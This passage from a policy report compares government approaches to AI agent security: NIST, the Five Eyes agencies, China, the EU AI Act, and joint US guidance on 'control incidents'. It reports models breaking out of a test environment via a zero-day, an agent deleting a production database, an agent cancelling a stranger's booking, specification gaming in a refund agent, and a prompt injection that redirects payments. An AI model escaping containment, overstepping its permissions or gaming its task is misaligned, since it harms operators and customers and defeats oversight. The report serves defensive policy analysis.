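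The hardest agents to manage are those that belong to someone else. A gym, for example, has little control over how its customers' agents identify themselves, and if a customer has shared a password with an agent, the gym may be unable to tell the two apart. NIST acknowledges the problem and says work on standards for it is at an early stage. According to Hogan Lovells, NIST's own project will initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

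In a reply to NIST's post, a commenter from Hushmesh, a company working on this problem, argued that agents operating across organisations need "a new architectural foundation". The commenter's reasoning was that each organisation inherits the weaknesses of whoever runs the other agents, and existing protocols do not reveal those weaknesses. Hushmesh has an interest in this conclusion, but its objection concerns the case that NIST postponed, so NIST's project will not address it soon.

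### Federal contracts

NIST's guidance is mostly voluntary, but a government can make security practices compulsory for its suppliers through contracts. Congress directed that the defence department's AI requirements draw on existing documents to the "maximum extent feasible", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. This is the clearest case of lawmakers choosing to extend existing frameworks. The wording allows new requirements where nothing suitable exists, and the department may need them, because its own guide found no applicable controls for several threats to agents.

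A second measure would apply to civilian purchases. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, has proposed a clause for AI suppliers. It would require them to keep all relevant logs, forensic images (exact copies of storage) and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. The clause was still a proposal when Crowell & Moring described it in May.

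This is an ordinary incident-response requirement that would help with agents too, but it covers keeping logs, not creating them. A supplier whose agent never recorded which documents it read could preserve every log it had and still be unable to explain a wrong payment. The 90 days also run from the incident, according to the wording Crowell & Moring quote, so if an agent leaked data slowly and nobody noticed for four months, the supplier could already have deleted the evidence. A stronger clause would specify what an agent's logs must contain and count the 90 days from when the incident is discovered.

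### What the Five Eyes agencies published next

The agencies' later publications keep to the May position on existing practice, though not always to its limit on tasks.

In June, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies urged leaders to "prioritize foundational cyber security practices and controls" and to give their security chiefs authority and resources, according to NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*. This is consistent with the May guidance, but it is weak evidence about how governments approach agents, because the statement is mainly about attackers who use AI. Installing updates quickly is a good defense against such attackers but does little to stop a company's own agent from misreading a ticket.

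The Australian Signals Directorate's advice of 24 July bears more directly on agents. ASD (2026) published it after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day) in outside software that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. Although the incident gave ASD a strong reason to call for a new discipline, it recommended least privilege, isolation, logging and human approval, and wrote that AI-specific measures "should complement, not replace" established practices.

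The July advice is looser than the May guidance about which tasks to give agents. ASD called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and told organisations to begin with "lower-risk use cases before expanding autonomy". This supports reading the May limit as a starting point. Yet in August, after the gym incident, ASD told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The difference may reflect the audience, since a company with a security team can expand an agent's access in stages, while most individuals have no good way to test an agent. But ASD also addressed the July advice to small and medium businesses, many of which have no security team either.

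Australia's ASD has also released guidance on agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. ASD says the harness affects security, governance and operational risk. The topic is specific to agents, but a harness is conventional software. A company can review its code, restrict its permissions and log what it does, so the guidance is easy to reconcile with the May position.

### China's agent policy

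China published a policy on agents on 8 May 2026, a week after the Five Eyes guidance. Crowell & Moring report that the policy sets out standardised safety principles for developing and deploying agents and promotes their rapid adoption. It supports "AI Plus", a national strategy that aims for 90% AI integration in key industries by 2030.

The Five Eyes guidance and China's policy reflect the priorities of the agencies that issued them. The Five Eyes guidance came from cybersecurity agencies and treats agents as a problem for security teams. China's policy came from its internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry, and it treats agents as a technology to regulate and promote together. The Five Eyes agencies urge caution about the pace of adoption, while China is pairing safety principles with an adoption target.

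Existing security law can still apply to agents even when a government writes a separate policy for them. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, sets general duties for companies that operate networks, and a company still has those duties when it connects an agent.

### The EU: a law for AI, not for agents

The European Union went further than the Five Eyes countries by writing a law specifically for AI, the AI Act. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act does not define agents. Legislators deliberately regulated AI systems in general so that the law would not need rewriting whenever the technology changed. Agents fit the Act's general definition of an AI system, which includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

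The Act's strictest duties for AI systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues say an agent's legal treatment depends on the field it works in, what it does there and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while a customer-service agent that issues refunds normally is not, even if the two have the same design and freedom to act. The customer-service agent could become high-risk if it helped to decide who gets credit or insurance. Crowell & Moring's statement that high-risk systems include "high-autonomy agents" is misleading, because autonomy alone does not make an agent high-risk.

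The refund agent would therefore probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, yet exceed the agencies' limit on task risk. The EU is concerned mainly with safety and people's rights, while the agencies are concerned mainly with what an attacker or an error could do to the organisation and its systems. A company that used its EU classification as a security rating could seriously underprotect an agent that moves money.

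Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

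These duties apply alongside the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of hardware and software products. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, provided the maker's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. So the AI Act, though written specifically for AI, relies partly on general product security rules.

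Companies still need more detail than either law gives. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the AI Act, including one on cybersecurity, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. When Nannini and colleagues published their analysis in April, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. They argue that a cybersecurity standard for systems that use tools will have to address where a company enforces an agent's permissions, and they want enforcement outside the model. Crane reached the same conclusion after losing his database, as did David C after studying prompt injection.

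Changes in an agent's behaviour are a bigger problem for the EU's approach. Under the Act, a provider assesses a high-risk system before selling it, and a "substantial modification" afterwards can require a new assessment. An agent's behaviour can change as its memory fills, even if nobody decides to modify it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider cannot trace these changes. Postponing the duties gives providers more time to solve this problem but does not remove it. The agencies face the same problem, but less is at stake for companies because the agencies' advice is voluntary.

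### A new kind of incident in an old framework

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, closely combines separate rules for agents with existing ones. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents do not act as intended or authorised. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in AI tests.

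The document introduces the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine the operator's policies or controls. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish this, where the AI system is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target. The two can overlap, but they are "not coextensive". An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without any attack on a computer.

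The definition excludes actions that an attacker instructed, for example through prompt injection. The table below gives one reading of how both definitions would apply to cases discussed earlier.

| Case | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the refund agent pay an attacker | No, because an attacker gave the instruction | Yes |
| The PocketOS agent deletes a production database | Yes | Probably, because the data became unavailable |
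| The gym agent cancels a stranger's booking | Unclear, because the user had set no rule against it | Probably, for the gym |
| The refund agent closes complaints without resolving them | Perhaps not, if it breaks no policy | No |

The first two rows support having both definitions, because a company needs to find the attacker in one case and learn why its agent ignored its limits in the other. Neither definition covers the mild specification gaming in the last row, which can harm customers for months, so a company would have to look for it through quality checks instead of its incident process.

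Most of the practices are not new, although the category is. Under the first practice, on technical controls, NIST, NSA and CISA list ten measures and link eight of them to entries in the Cybersecurity Framework. A ninth refers to SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response. Only the advice to give agents clear instructions about their task and its limits has no such reference. Some familiar measures come with a new assumption, such as that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Security teams have always had to fix misconfigurations, but usually not because their own software might exploit them.

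Governments can therefore combine the two approaches. A government can publish a separate document for agents, as the agencies did in May, and fill it largely with general controls. It can also pass a separate law and let companies satisfy part of it through general product security. It would conflict with the agencies' advice for a company to run a separate set of controls for agents, with its own staff and incident process, without reference to the rest of its security, but none of the American or European measures requires this.

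New concepts can also move from separate documents into general ones. In May, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and on 2 November it published the findings as *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from malfunctions or unintended actions, and it lists an update to SP 800-61 among the main areas for future work. If that update adopts the concept of a control incident, security teams will find it in the guide they already use for stolen passwords and ransomware.
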